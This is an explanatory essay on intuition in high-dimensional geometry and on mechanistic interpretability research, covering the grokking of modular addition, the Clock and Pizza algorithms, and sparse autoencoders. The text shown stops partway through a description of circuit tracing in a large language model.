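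## Geometry in thousands of dimensions and how mathematicians handle it

Mathematicians reason about spaces with thousands of dimensions without experiencing one. Everyday intuition misleads them there, as it does everyone else, but they can calculate where it fails. Most of the calculations need only the distance formula taught in school, which works for any number of coordinates. For example, the point (2, 3, 5, 7) in four-dimensional space is √(4 + 9 + 25 + 49), or about 9.3, from the origin.

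### A cloud with an empty middle

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) begins with the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In its standard form, the values average 0, and about 68% of them fall between −1 and 1. Drawing two such values as the coordinates of each point produces a cloud that is thickest in the middle. One might expect the same of a cloud with 4,096 coordinates per point.

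A point's distance from the centre is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Each square averages 1, so 4,096 of them add up to about 4,096, and the distance is about 64. The sum has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90, but adding 90 to 4,096 raises the square root by only 0.7. More than 99% of the points therefore lie between 62 and 66 units from the centre, and almost none are near it. Leavitt and Morcos compare this shape to a soap bubble.

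The centre is still the densest place, meaning that a tiny region there is more likely to contain a point than one of the same size anywhere else. But there is very little space near the centre. In three dimensions, a thin shell at distance 64 has four times the volume of an equally thin shell at distance 32. In 4,096 dimensions it has 2 to the power of 4,095 times the volume, which easily outweighs the outer shell's lower density.

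The points are also almost equally far from one another. Two points are usually 90.5 apart, give or take 1, so a point's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than the rest.

### Hamming's box

Engineers also work in high-dimensional spaces. In *n-Dimensional Space*, Hamming (1995) looked back on 30 years at Bell Telephone Laboratories and realised that the design problems in its large projects had all been high-dimensional, with one dimension for each design parameter. *High dimensional thought experiment from Hamming* describes an example he used to show that people have poor intuition for these spaces.

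A square with sides of length 4 has room for four circles of radius 1, one in each corner, with centres at (±1, ±1). A fifth circle fits in the gap in the middle. The middle of the square is √2, or about 1.41, from the centre of each corner circle, and the corner circle takes up 1 of that distance, so the fifth circle has a radius of about 0.41. In a cube of the same width, eight corner balls of radius 1 leave room for a middle ball of radius √3 − 1, or about 0.73. In *n* dimensions the middle ball has a radius of √*n* − 1, while the walls are always 2 from the middle.

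| Dimensions | Balls in the corners | Radius of the middle ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 9 | 512 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.16 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 63 |

In four dimensions the middle ball is as large as the others, and in nine it touches the walls. From ten dimensions on it sticks out of the box, although the corner balls still surround it.

*Higher Dimensional Spheres are not spiky* disputes some people's conclusion that high-dimensional balls must be spiky, and a comment there suggests that the cube is the spiky object. In *n* dimensions, the corners of Hamming's box are 2√*n* from the middle. In 4,096 dimensions that distance is 128, but the walls are still only 2 away. The corner balls move outwards with the corners, and the middle ball bulges through the centres of the walls, where no other ball is near. The corners also get sharper. A square fills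 a quarter of the space immediately around its corner and a cube fills an eighth, but a ten-dimensional cube fills only 1/1,024. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, compares the high-dimensional cube to a hedgehog.

Because corners take up so much of a high-dimensional cube, a ball inside it can't fill much of the space. According to *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* in American Scientist, a circle fills 79% of the square around it and a ball fills 52% of its cube, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of its cube.

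In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. In his public talk *Higher dimensions*, the mathematician Henry Cohn explains that shrinking a ball to 90% of its radius multiplies its volume by 0.9 once for each dimension. In 1,000 dimensions, the smaller ball has 0.9^1,000 of the original volume, which is less than one part in 10^45.

Suppose one of Hamming's engineers picks each of a design's 1,000 parameters at random from its permitted range. The chance that none of them lands in the top or bottom 5% of its range is again 0.9^1,000. Practically every such design is extreme in some respect, so the engineer would be wrong to picture a typical one as moderate in everything.

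### Random directions

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are orthogonal. In three dimensions, the direction (1, 1, 1) has a cosine of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each axis, which is an angle of about 55 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, the direction with all entries equal to 1 has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each axis. The angle is about 89.1 degrees, so this direction is nearly orthogonal to every axis.

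Random directions behave in much the same way. To find the typical cosine between two of them, a mathematician can rotate the coordinates so that the first direction becomes the first axis. If the second direction has length 1, the cosine is its first coordinate. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each square averages 1/*n*. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*.

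The cosine of the angle between two random directions in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n. In three dimensions this is 0.58, and an angle of 30 degrees would not be surprising. In 4,096 dimensions it is 0.016, and more than 95% of random pairs are within two degrees of a right angle.

### Counting nearly orthogonal directions

How many more than 4,096 directions can fit in a space of 4,096 dimensions depends on how far the angles between them may be from 90 degrees. Let ε be the largest absolute value allowed for the cosine of the angle between any two directions. If ε is 0.1, every angle must be between about 84 and 96 degrees. For a given ε, a short argument gives a minimum number of directions that can fit.

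1. For two random directions, the probability that the cosine is larger than ε in size is at most 2exp(−*n*ε²/2), where exp means *e*, about 2.718, raised to a power. With *n* = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this is less than three in a billion.
2. A batch of *N* random directions contains fewer than *N*²/2 pairs. The average number of bad pairs in a batch is therefore less than *N*²/2 × 2exp(−*n*ε²/2), or *N*²exp(−*n*ε²/2).
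3. If *N* is exp(*n*ε²/4), its square is exp(*n*ε²/2), and the limit on the average becomes 1.
4. A batch can't contain a fraction of a bad pair. If the average is below 1, at least one batch must have none.

With *n* = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions. With ε = 0.2, which allows angles from about 78 to 102 degrees, it guarantees about 6 × 10^17. Such a space can therefore hold far more nearly orthogonal directions than it has dimensions.

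However, the extra directions do not add dimensions to the space. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) distinguishes the dimension of a space from the number of directions in use and the number active in any one state. If 28,000 directions share 4,096 dimensions, nobody can set the positions along all of them independently, because 4,096 numbers fix the whole state.

The number of directions active at once matters because each one interferes slightly with the others. Suppose a researcher wants to measure how strongly one direction is active while *k* others are active at strength 1. In 4,096 dimensions, each of the others typically adds or subtracts about 1/64. These errors partly cancel, so their total is typically about √*k*/64. With 16 other directions active, the error is about 0.06, which may be tolerable. With 4,096, it is about 1, as large as the signal. A network that relies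 on superposition, which means storing more features than it has dimensions, can therefore store a very large number of features as long as only a few are active at a time.

Random batches guarantee only 28,000 directions. Choosing directions one at a time guarantees more, because each choice rules out at most 2exp(−*n*ε²/2) of all possible directions. With ε = 0.1, this allows at least 390 million choices. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) credits Paul Kainen and Věra Kůrková with a guarantee of exp(*n*ε²/2), twice that number. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), they discovered in 1993 that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

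Nobody knows the maximum number of nearly orthogonal directions. Finding it is a form of the sphere packing problem, which is to fit as many balls as possible into a space without overlap. Luisto calculates an upper limit from the area that each direction takes up on the surface of a sphere. For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the limit is more than 10^711. This may be far too high, because the same method gives a limit of about 10^618 for exactly orthogonal directions, when the correct maximum is 4,096.

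The guarantees can also be far too low. The standard version of BERT, an older language model, represents each word or piece of a word as a list of 768 numbers. With 768 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the argument from random batches guarantees only 6 directions, although 768 exactly orthogonal ones exist. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a well-known theorem about fitting points into fewer dimensions, guarantees only 13, even if cosines can be as large as a third. Yet Luisto found 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions by computer, with no cosine above 0.083. In 32 dimensions, the best set of 8,000 had cosines as large as 0.498. A theorem that is very informative for one number of dimensions may therefore be almost useless for another, and someone who has learned only the theorem may not notice.

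### Saying "fourteen" very loudly

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, famously advised students dealing with a 14-dimensional space to picture a three-dimensional one and "say 'fourteen' to yourself very loudly." The advice appears on a lecture slide by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*. They add that everyone does this, but warn that going from 13 dimensions to 14 creates as much extra complexity as going from two to three.

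Hinton was teaching about the perceptron, a simple network that gives a yes-or-no answer. Each point in the 14-dimensional space is a possible setting of the network's 14 weights. Each training example defines a flat boundary through the origin, and a setting gives the right answer for that example only if its point is on the correct side. According to the recorded lecture, *A geometrical view of perceptrons*, the average of two settings that work for every example also works.

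A three-dimensional picture makes this look obvious, and the algebra confirms it for any number of weights. Suppose the correct answer to an example is yes, so the weighted sum must be positive. If the two settings give sums of 2 and 4, averaging the settings gives a sum of 3, which is also positive.

The picture works here because the claim involves only three vectors at a time (the two settings and one example). Any three vectors lie in a subspace of at most three dimensions, so a three-dimensional picture of them is exact. Such pictures fail for the Gaussian cloud and Hamming's box because those questions concern volume or many directions at once. This may be why a book passage quoted in *Why do 3D mental pictures usually suffice for high-dimensional geometry?* calls it a "dirty little secret" that geometers' mental pictures have two or three dimensions, and says these are usually enough.

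People correct some of their mental pictures with simple rules. In ordinary space, two flat sheets that aren't parallel cross along a line. A blog post, *Why the First “High Dimension” is Six or Maybe Five*, explains that two sheets generally meet at a single point in four dimensions and miss each other in five. The dimension of the overlap is generally the sum of the two objects' dimensions minus the dimension of the space. For two sheets, this gives 2 + 2 − 4 = 0 in four dimensions, which is a point, and 2 + 2 − 5 = −1 in five, which means there is no overlap.

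According to the post, high-dimensional space therefore starts at five or six dimensions, and low-dimensional intuition breaks down rapidly beyond that. But the threshold depends on the question. The middle ball in Hamming's box reaches the walls at nine dimensions, while with ε = 0.1 the argument from random batches guarantees more than *n* directions only from about 3,200 dimensions.

### Algebra, probability, examples and symmetry

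Cohn doesn't believe anyone can visualise a thousand dimensions. He finds algebra the easiest route, because adding dimensions then just means adding variables. The narrator of a lesson on Nagwa, an education site, compares purely analytic reasoning to flying through clouds on instruments. The pilot can arrive safely without seeing anything, but has to trust the readings.

Other mathematicians build up something closer to intuition. *Intuitive crutches for higher dimensional thinking* (임은천, 2015) reproduces a discussion from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. The person who started it wanted tricks for seeing higher-dimensional shapes, and wondered whether getting used to such shapes was the best anyone could do. In the top answer, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested thinking of a high-dimensional space as the set of possible states of something familiar. A megapixel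 image, for example, is a point in a space of a million dimensions, and changing the image moves the point. Sound waves, ecosystems and voting populations can be treated the same way. Tao wrote that people can eventually merge their intuitions about such things with spatial intuition, but that this takes both theory and practice. He limited this to the geometry of vector spaces and said he had not learned the tricks that topologists use.

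He also interprets the concentration of a ball's volume near its surface in terms of probability, as a case of the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent trials is usually close to the expected value. The connection is easy to see in the Gaussian cloud, where each squared coordinate is one trial and the average of the squared coordinates is almost always close to 1.

Coin tosses give a more familiar example of the empty middle. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and somebody tosses it 4,096 times. The most likely single sequence is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of each toss. But nobody will ever see that sequence, because there are vastly more sequences with about 2,458 heads. The all-heads sequence corresponds to the centre of the cloud, and the mixed sequences correspond to the shell.

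Many mathematicians also rely on stock examples. *Examples in Mathematics* quotes Paul Halmos, who first built up a large stack of examples whenever he wanted to learn something new. Hamming's box is a useful example because anyone who remembers it can quickly test a claim about balls and cubes. *understanding math* similarly describes a mathematician's progress as a growing arsenal, faster thinking through practice, and more examples to try. This is close to Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition. But Alexander Grothendieck, one of the most successful mathematicians of the last century, seemed to rely very little on examples.

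Symmetry reduces the work. Calculating the typical cosine took only a few lines because no axis was special, so one coordinate could stand for all 4,096. Symmetry also helps with sphere packing. Apart from the three lowest dimensions, mathematicians know the densest packing only in dimensions 8 and 24, and in both it is extraordinarily symmetrical. Cohn says nobody knows whether the best packing in a million dimensions is ordered like a crystal or disordered like a lump of dirt.

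These are mathematicians' own descriptions of their thinking, which are weaker evidence than a test would be. Specialists can overrate their understanding, and nobody in these accounts had to answer unfamiliar questions under time pressure. Still, high-dimensional geometry meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, because it is perfectly regular and mathematicians can often check their guesses by calculation within minutes.

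### Leavitt and Morcos on unverified intuition

Leavitt and Morcos argue that people who study neural networks have relied too much on intuition, and that this has sometimes produced misleading conclusions. They call intuition essential for building understanding, but say researchers must verify its basis each time they extend it to a more complicated case.

One of their examples, from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, depends on the empty middle of the Gaussian cloud. It involves a neuron that responds to images of random noise, like the static on an old television. To find out what the neuron detects, a researcher may have a computer generate its "optimal" image, which may be a plain grey square. Grey is the centre of the cloud of noise images, where every pixel has its average value, but real noise almost never looks like that. The researcher would conclude that the neuron detects grey squares,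 even though it responds to images full of static.

Leavitt and Morcos also think people are tempted to focus on single neurons because they are easier to picture than high-dimensional spaces. They warn that an attractive picture can make people feel strongly that they understand something, whether or not the picture is accurate. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly identical maps. Those maps therefore can't explain what the networks had learned. Many looked much like the output of a simple program that finds edges, which people already find interesting.

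Mathematicians mostly avoid this problem because they don't count a picture as proof. Visual thinking has come back into favour among them, but *The Epistemology of Visual Thinking in Mathematics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that attitudes to its use as evidence remain mixed. Somebody who pictures the middle ball inside Hamming's box can compute √10 − 1 and see that the picture is wrong. A researcher who pictures how a network works usually has no formula to check against, so she has to run an experiment that could prove her wrong, such as the one with random weights, though high-dimensional intuition can suggest which experiment to run.

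### Typical points and particular directions

A good sense of high-dimensional geometry helps such a researcher mainly because she knows what to expect by chance. Suppose she finds two directions in a 4,096-dimensional network with a cosine of 0.3, which is an angle of about 73 degrees. That is 19 standard deviations from the average for two random directions, so the resemblance needs an explanation. In three dimensions, the same angle would be unremarkable.

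The comparison with random directions can mislead, because networks don't place their vectors at random. Luisto measured the cosines between the vectors that language models assign to words and pieces of words before processing any context. For the smallest GPT-2, which uses 768 numbers per vector, random vectors would have cosines that average zero and are typically about 0.04 in size. The actual average was 0.27, and a quarter of the pairs were above 0.3. The average was 0.53 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but only 0.02 for RoBERTa, a related model. A cosine of 0.3 between two words is therefore quite ordinary in GPT-2, but researchers have to measure the model's vectors to know that.

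A network's states may also occupy far fewer dimensions than there are numbers in the list that describes them. *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) describes recordings from hundreds of grid cells, which help an animal navigate, in rats. The activity mostly stayed within about six dimensions, where it lay on a doughnut-shaped surface on which two numbers are enough to give a position. The typical cosine between random directions is 0.41 in six dimensions but 0.1 in a hundred, so someone who counted cells instead of measuring the activity would badly misjudge which resemblances were surprising.

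Even with the right number of dimensions, geometry doesn't reveal what any particular direction means. Rotating the whole Gaussian cloud would leave every length and angle in it unchanged, so all the calculations about it would give the same results. These calculations are easy because they treat every direction alike, but that also means they can't show which direction a network uses for French text and which for plural nouns. To learn that, a researcher has to find out which inputs move the network's state along a direction and what the later layers do when it moves.

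## A small network understood completely

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) works out what the important directions in one small network mean. The network only adds two numbers modulo 113. It is a one-layer transformer, a miniature of the design behind language models. Lucius Bushnaq counts this work as one of the few convincing successes of interpretability research.

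### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Adding modulo 113 means adding as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. A 12-hour clock works the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 50 hours after 100 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 passes through the training sums, it had memorised them but still failed on the others. It started to get nearly all of the others right only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

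The network had learned to place numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, each number is *k*/113 of a full turn past the previous one. With *k* = 1, the number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees.

1. The network turns each number into a point on the circle, whose coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. For 100 these are (0.750, −0.662), and for 50 they are (−0.935, 0.354).
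2. It adds the two angles. Since it has coordinates and not angles, it needs two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The result is (−0.47, 0.88), which is the point at 117.9 degrees, where 37 sits. The full turn drops out without any subtraction.
3. It compares this point with the point for every possible answer *c*, by multiplying their coordinates entry by entry and adding the products. This gives the cosine of the angle between them, cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is 1 for the right answer and less for any other.
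4. It does this at several frequencies, adds up each answer's scores, and favours the answer with the highest total.

### Why the network needs several frequencies

With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer, 37, scores 1 and its neighbour 38 scores 0.998, so a tiny error in the calculation could put a wrong answer first. Using another frequency by itself only changes which answers come close. At *k* = 14, the number 38 scores just 0.71, but 29 and 45 score 0.998.

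The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, some possible answers to 100 + 50 score as follows (entries are rounded, so a total can be off by 0.01).

| Answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 29 or 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
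| 21 or 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No other wrong answer scores higher than 21 and 53, so the right answer leads by 2.41 instead of 0.002. The trained network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, which changes the totals a little.

### From 512 numbers to five circles

The network represents each input as a list of 128 numbers. Its main calculation then takes place in 512 neurons, and so in 512 dimensions. Nanda and colleagues found that the output depends almost entirely on ten directions in that space, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. They used only these ten directions to rebuild the weights between the neurons and the output, and the result differed from the original weights by less than 0.55% of their overall size.

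They tested the explanation by altering the network and measuring its loss, a penalty that is zero when the network gives the right answer a probability of 1. The loss is 4.73 when the network spreads the probability evenly over all 113 answers.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
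| Replace the output with the formula | 0.00000005 |

The network did worse than guessing without the ten directions, but slightly better than before with only those directions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. These results are stronger evidence than finding that Donkey Kong fails without a particular transistor, because the researchers had a formula for what each part contributes. With five fitted weights, the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in more than 1.4 million output scores.

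The same explanation held for four more networks that started from different random weights, though each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones. A person studying a new network therefore has to find its frequencies again, but can use the same method.

People could understand this network without picturing 512 dimensions. They could study the five circles one at a time, each in two dimensions, because the network multiplies numbers only within a frequency and adds the results across frequencies. Chunking works here because most interactions stay inside a group. Most of the neurons also fit these groups. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity, while the other 79 fit less neatly. Replacing all 433 with their formulas left the network's accuracy unchanged.

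### What someone who knows the algorithm can predict

A person who knows the five frequencies and their weights can estimate the network's scores for any sum without running it. She can predict that 100 + 50 and 75 + 75 will get almost the same scores, because the formula depends only on the total. She can also predict which mistakes a damaged network is closest to making. In the equal-weights example, removing frequency 52 leaves the correct answer, 37, with a score of 4 and raises 21 and 53 to 3.24, so its lead shrinks from 2.41 to 0.76. Someone who had only seen the network's correct answers would have no reason to single out 21 and 53.

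The algorithm also explains the late jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues tested saved copies of the network from earlier in training, using only the five frequencies. The circles formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on the test sums stayed low. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. The researchers link this to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that work with small weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that a related theory by Varma and colleagues correctly predicted "ungrokking", a new effect in which a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising.

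However, the researchers needed the finished algorithm before they could look for its beginnings, and they could not predict when the jump would come. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since shown how to predict part of the outcome for an even simpler network. Each neuron starts training with a mixture of frequencies. The paper proves that the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grows fastest and takes over, so someone who inspected the random starting weights could predict which frequency a neuron will end up with. The main proofs are for neurons that square their input, which real networks rarely use.

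People can also build such a network without training it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a recipe that sets the weights to cosines of chosen frequencies, each shifted by a random angle, and proves that the chance of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. By Lillicrap and Kording's demanding standard, people should be able to write a powerful network directly. People can now write a network directly for this task, but it is not a powerful one.

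### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some did not use the procedure described above, which they call the Clock. The Clock needs to multiply coordinates, which a transformer can do with attention, the component that sets how much each part of the input contributes. When the researchers fixed the attention so that both numbers always contributed equally, the networks tended to use another algorithm, the Pizza.

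A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, as does the point halfway between 12 and 4. The point halfway between 10 and 6 lies towards 8, directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite pizza slices. The pair of slices containing the midpoint is enough to determine the answer.

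The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The numbers 11 and 5 also add up to 4, but their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. With 59 hours no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The Pizza's score for these pairs is close to zero, because it is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)|, which is nearly zero for them.

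When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, this formula explained 99% of the variation in its output, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. Their Clock network got every sum right with three circles. They also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side, and others that didn't arrange the numbers in circles at all.

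So a person who fully understood Nanda's network could be wrong about a very similar one. She would expect the right answer to score the same for every pair of numbers, but in a Pizza network it scores much lower for some pairs. She wouldn't discover the mistake by checking the answers, because both kinds of network get essentially all of them right.

### Disagreements about the middle step

The 2023 account was also incomplete. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier researchers had described the neurons' inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. A neuron can only add up its inputs and replace a negative result with zero, so it isn't obvious how it could help to compute the cosine of a sum.

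For Pizza networks, Yip and colleagues found that the neurons jointly estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is two thirds of cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), the score the network needs, where angles are measured in units of 2π/59. With enough evenly spread neurons, the rectangles come close to this area. This let Yip and colleagues prove limits on the neurons' error from the weights alone, without trying every sum.

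*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) goes further for a related family of tasks by turning an explanation of a network into a proof of a minimum accuracy. The proof gave a useful guarantee for most of the trained networks, which otherwise come with none. Such a guarantee matters little for addition modulo 113, where anyone can check all 12,769 sums in a moment, but checking every input soon becomes impossible as tasks get larger.

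*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It compares that algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10, because each remainder narrows the choice. A prime like 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but the frequencies narrow the choice approximately. In the example above, frequency 14 favours 37 along with 29, 45, 21 and 53. Frequency 35 counts against 29 and 45, and frequency 52 counts against 21 and 53.

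They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows very slowly as the modulus increases. By their formula, with a modulus of 113, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of 0.4 or more. With a modulus of a million, twelve are enough for a lead of 1.2. So a much bigger task of this kind would need only a few more circles.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then compared hundreds of trained networks and reexamined the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Within one frequency, the inputs to its neurons formed a flat disc, almost exactly as in a Pizza network. The paper concludes that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally in practice.

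This needn't overturn Nanda's formula for the output, because the dispute is about how networks arrive there. Someone who only wants to predict a network's answer can treat the two designs as one, much as programmers did with the six models of System/360, but the difference matters for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong. "Completely" was still too strong a word in 2023, and may be today. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer makes some networks switch from using every available frequency to using a handful, and they find it worrying that such questions remain open for such a simple task.

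### Circles in language models

Researchers have found related structure in models not trained specifically for arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three language models represent numbers along a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into the helix for the sum, using a method similar to the Clock algorithm.

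Knowing the small network can also mislead people about large ones. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that the language model Llama answers cyclic questions, such as those about months, through ordinary addition in base ten. It uses circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, rather than the 12-position circle a reader might expect for months. The researchers located these circles with addition problems, and altering the circles changed the model's answers to the cyclic questions. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) cautions that models with similar representations of numbers can still differ fundamentally in how they function, so finding a circle isn't enough to identify the algorithm.

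### A task with a short solution

Nanda and colleagues may have succeeded because they chose a task with a short mathematical solution. The task fits in one line of code, `(a + b) % 113`, and researchers can list every input with its correct answer. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that findings from such toy models may not apply to large networks. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that larger models use more mechanisms, which are also larger.

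The choice of task doesn't make the discovery trivial, though, because the network didn't use the obvious method of adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Starting with a task whose answers are known was also sensible, for the same reason that Jonas and Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor.

Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay on mathematics funding, that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised its waves and frequencies as Fourier analysis, a standard branch of mathematics. If they hadn't known Fourier analysis, in Park's view, the same weights would have looked like noise.

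This nearly happened with multiplication. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found that a pattern appears when the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then repeat. Multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their positions in this list, counting from 0. For 2 times 4, the positions also happen to be 2 and 4. Their sum, 6, leads back to the start of the list, so the answer is 1. (Ordinary multiplication gives 8, which also leaves a remainder of 1.) The new order turns multiplication into addition on a six-hour clock, and a few frequencies are then enough.

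Nguyen's result is encouraging because a network that looked complicated turned out to be simple. But he had to know which order to try, which number theorists had worked out long before anyone trained a neural network. No existing theory tells researchers how to rearrange a language model's activations so that its knowledge of French or balloons looks equally simple. Researchers also can't list every sentence the model might receive, so even a good explanation will be much harder to check.

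## A large language model mapped in part

A text of 100 letters can take 26^100 forms, a number with 142 digits, so nobody can check an explanation of a language model against every input. Programmers can't check ordinary software against every input either, so they read the code, which is a fairly short description of what the program does with every input. Olah bases his case for interpretability on this approach. A network's weights are also a finite description, if people can learn to read them.

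Someone who knows a program's operations still needs to know what its variables represent. The line `y = x + 5` means little without that knowledge, and Olah's reverse engineer has no variable names to help her. In a network, weights take the place of instructions, and activations that of memory. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so a person can interpret it only if they know what both activations represent.

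He considers this more fundamental than modularity, the division of a system into self-contained blocks. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but he calls the idea of a program whose memory has no meaningful variables "terrifying". If researchers could find a network's variables, each weight would become a separate fact about two features that someone could learn without learning the rest. Although a specialist in one weight would know very little, this is close to what people would need to divide the work.

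Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the search harder than it would be if every neuron were a variable. Still, features often line up with single neurons. According to Olah, the rule that each neuron applies to its own sum encourages this, much as processors that work on whole bytes encourage programmers to keep one thing in each byte.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

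Researchers attribute this partly to superposition. A model that stores more features than it has neurons has to let features share neurons, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

Features are hard to recover when they share neurons. Suppose two neurons store three features, A, B and C, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If a researcher observes the state (1, 0), the obvious explanation is that A is active at strength 1. But A at strength 2, with B and C at strength 1 each, would produce the same state. She has to assume that the explanation with the least activity is right. She also has to find the three directions, which she doesn't know in advance.

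A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to do both. It turns an activation vector into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions, each scaled by its strength. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total feature strength. In the example, both explanations rebuild (1, 0) exactly, but A alone has a total strength of 1 and the other explanation has 4, so A alone gets the smaller penalty. Training produces a dictionary of directions. To find out what an entry means, a researcher reads the passages of text that activate it most strongly and then labels it.

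Sensible labels don't prove that the entries are the variables the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data made from features they had chosen, so they knew the right answer, as Jonas and Kording did with their chip. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activations, but the result is a reason not to assume that a dictionary is a complete list of parts.

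### Tracing the capital of Texas

A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing how features affect one another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Each trace covers a single prompt.

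1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons do, using features in place of neurons. For Haiku it has 30 million features. The model with these substitutes is the replacement model.
2. They run a prompt and compare the replacement's activations with the original's. They add the differences back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, so that the two match exactly on this prompt. They also copy the original's attention, which moves information between words, and hold it fixed.
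3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later one, by multiplying its strength by the weight between them. A feature with strength 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
4. They discard the features and connections that hardly affect the answer, and group the remaining features by hand.

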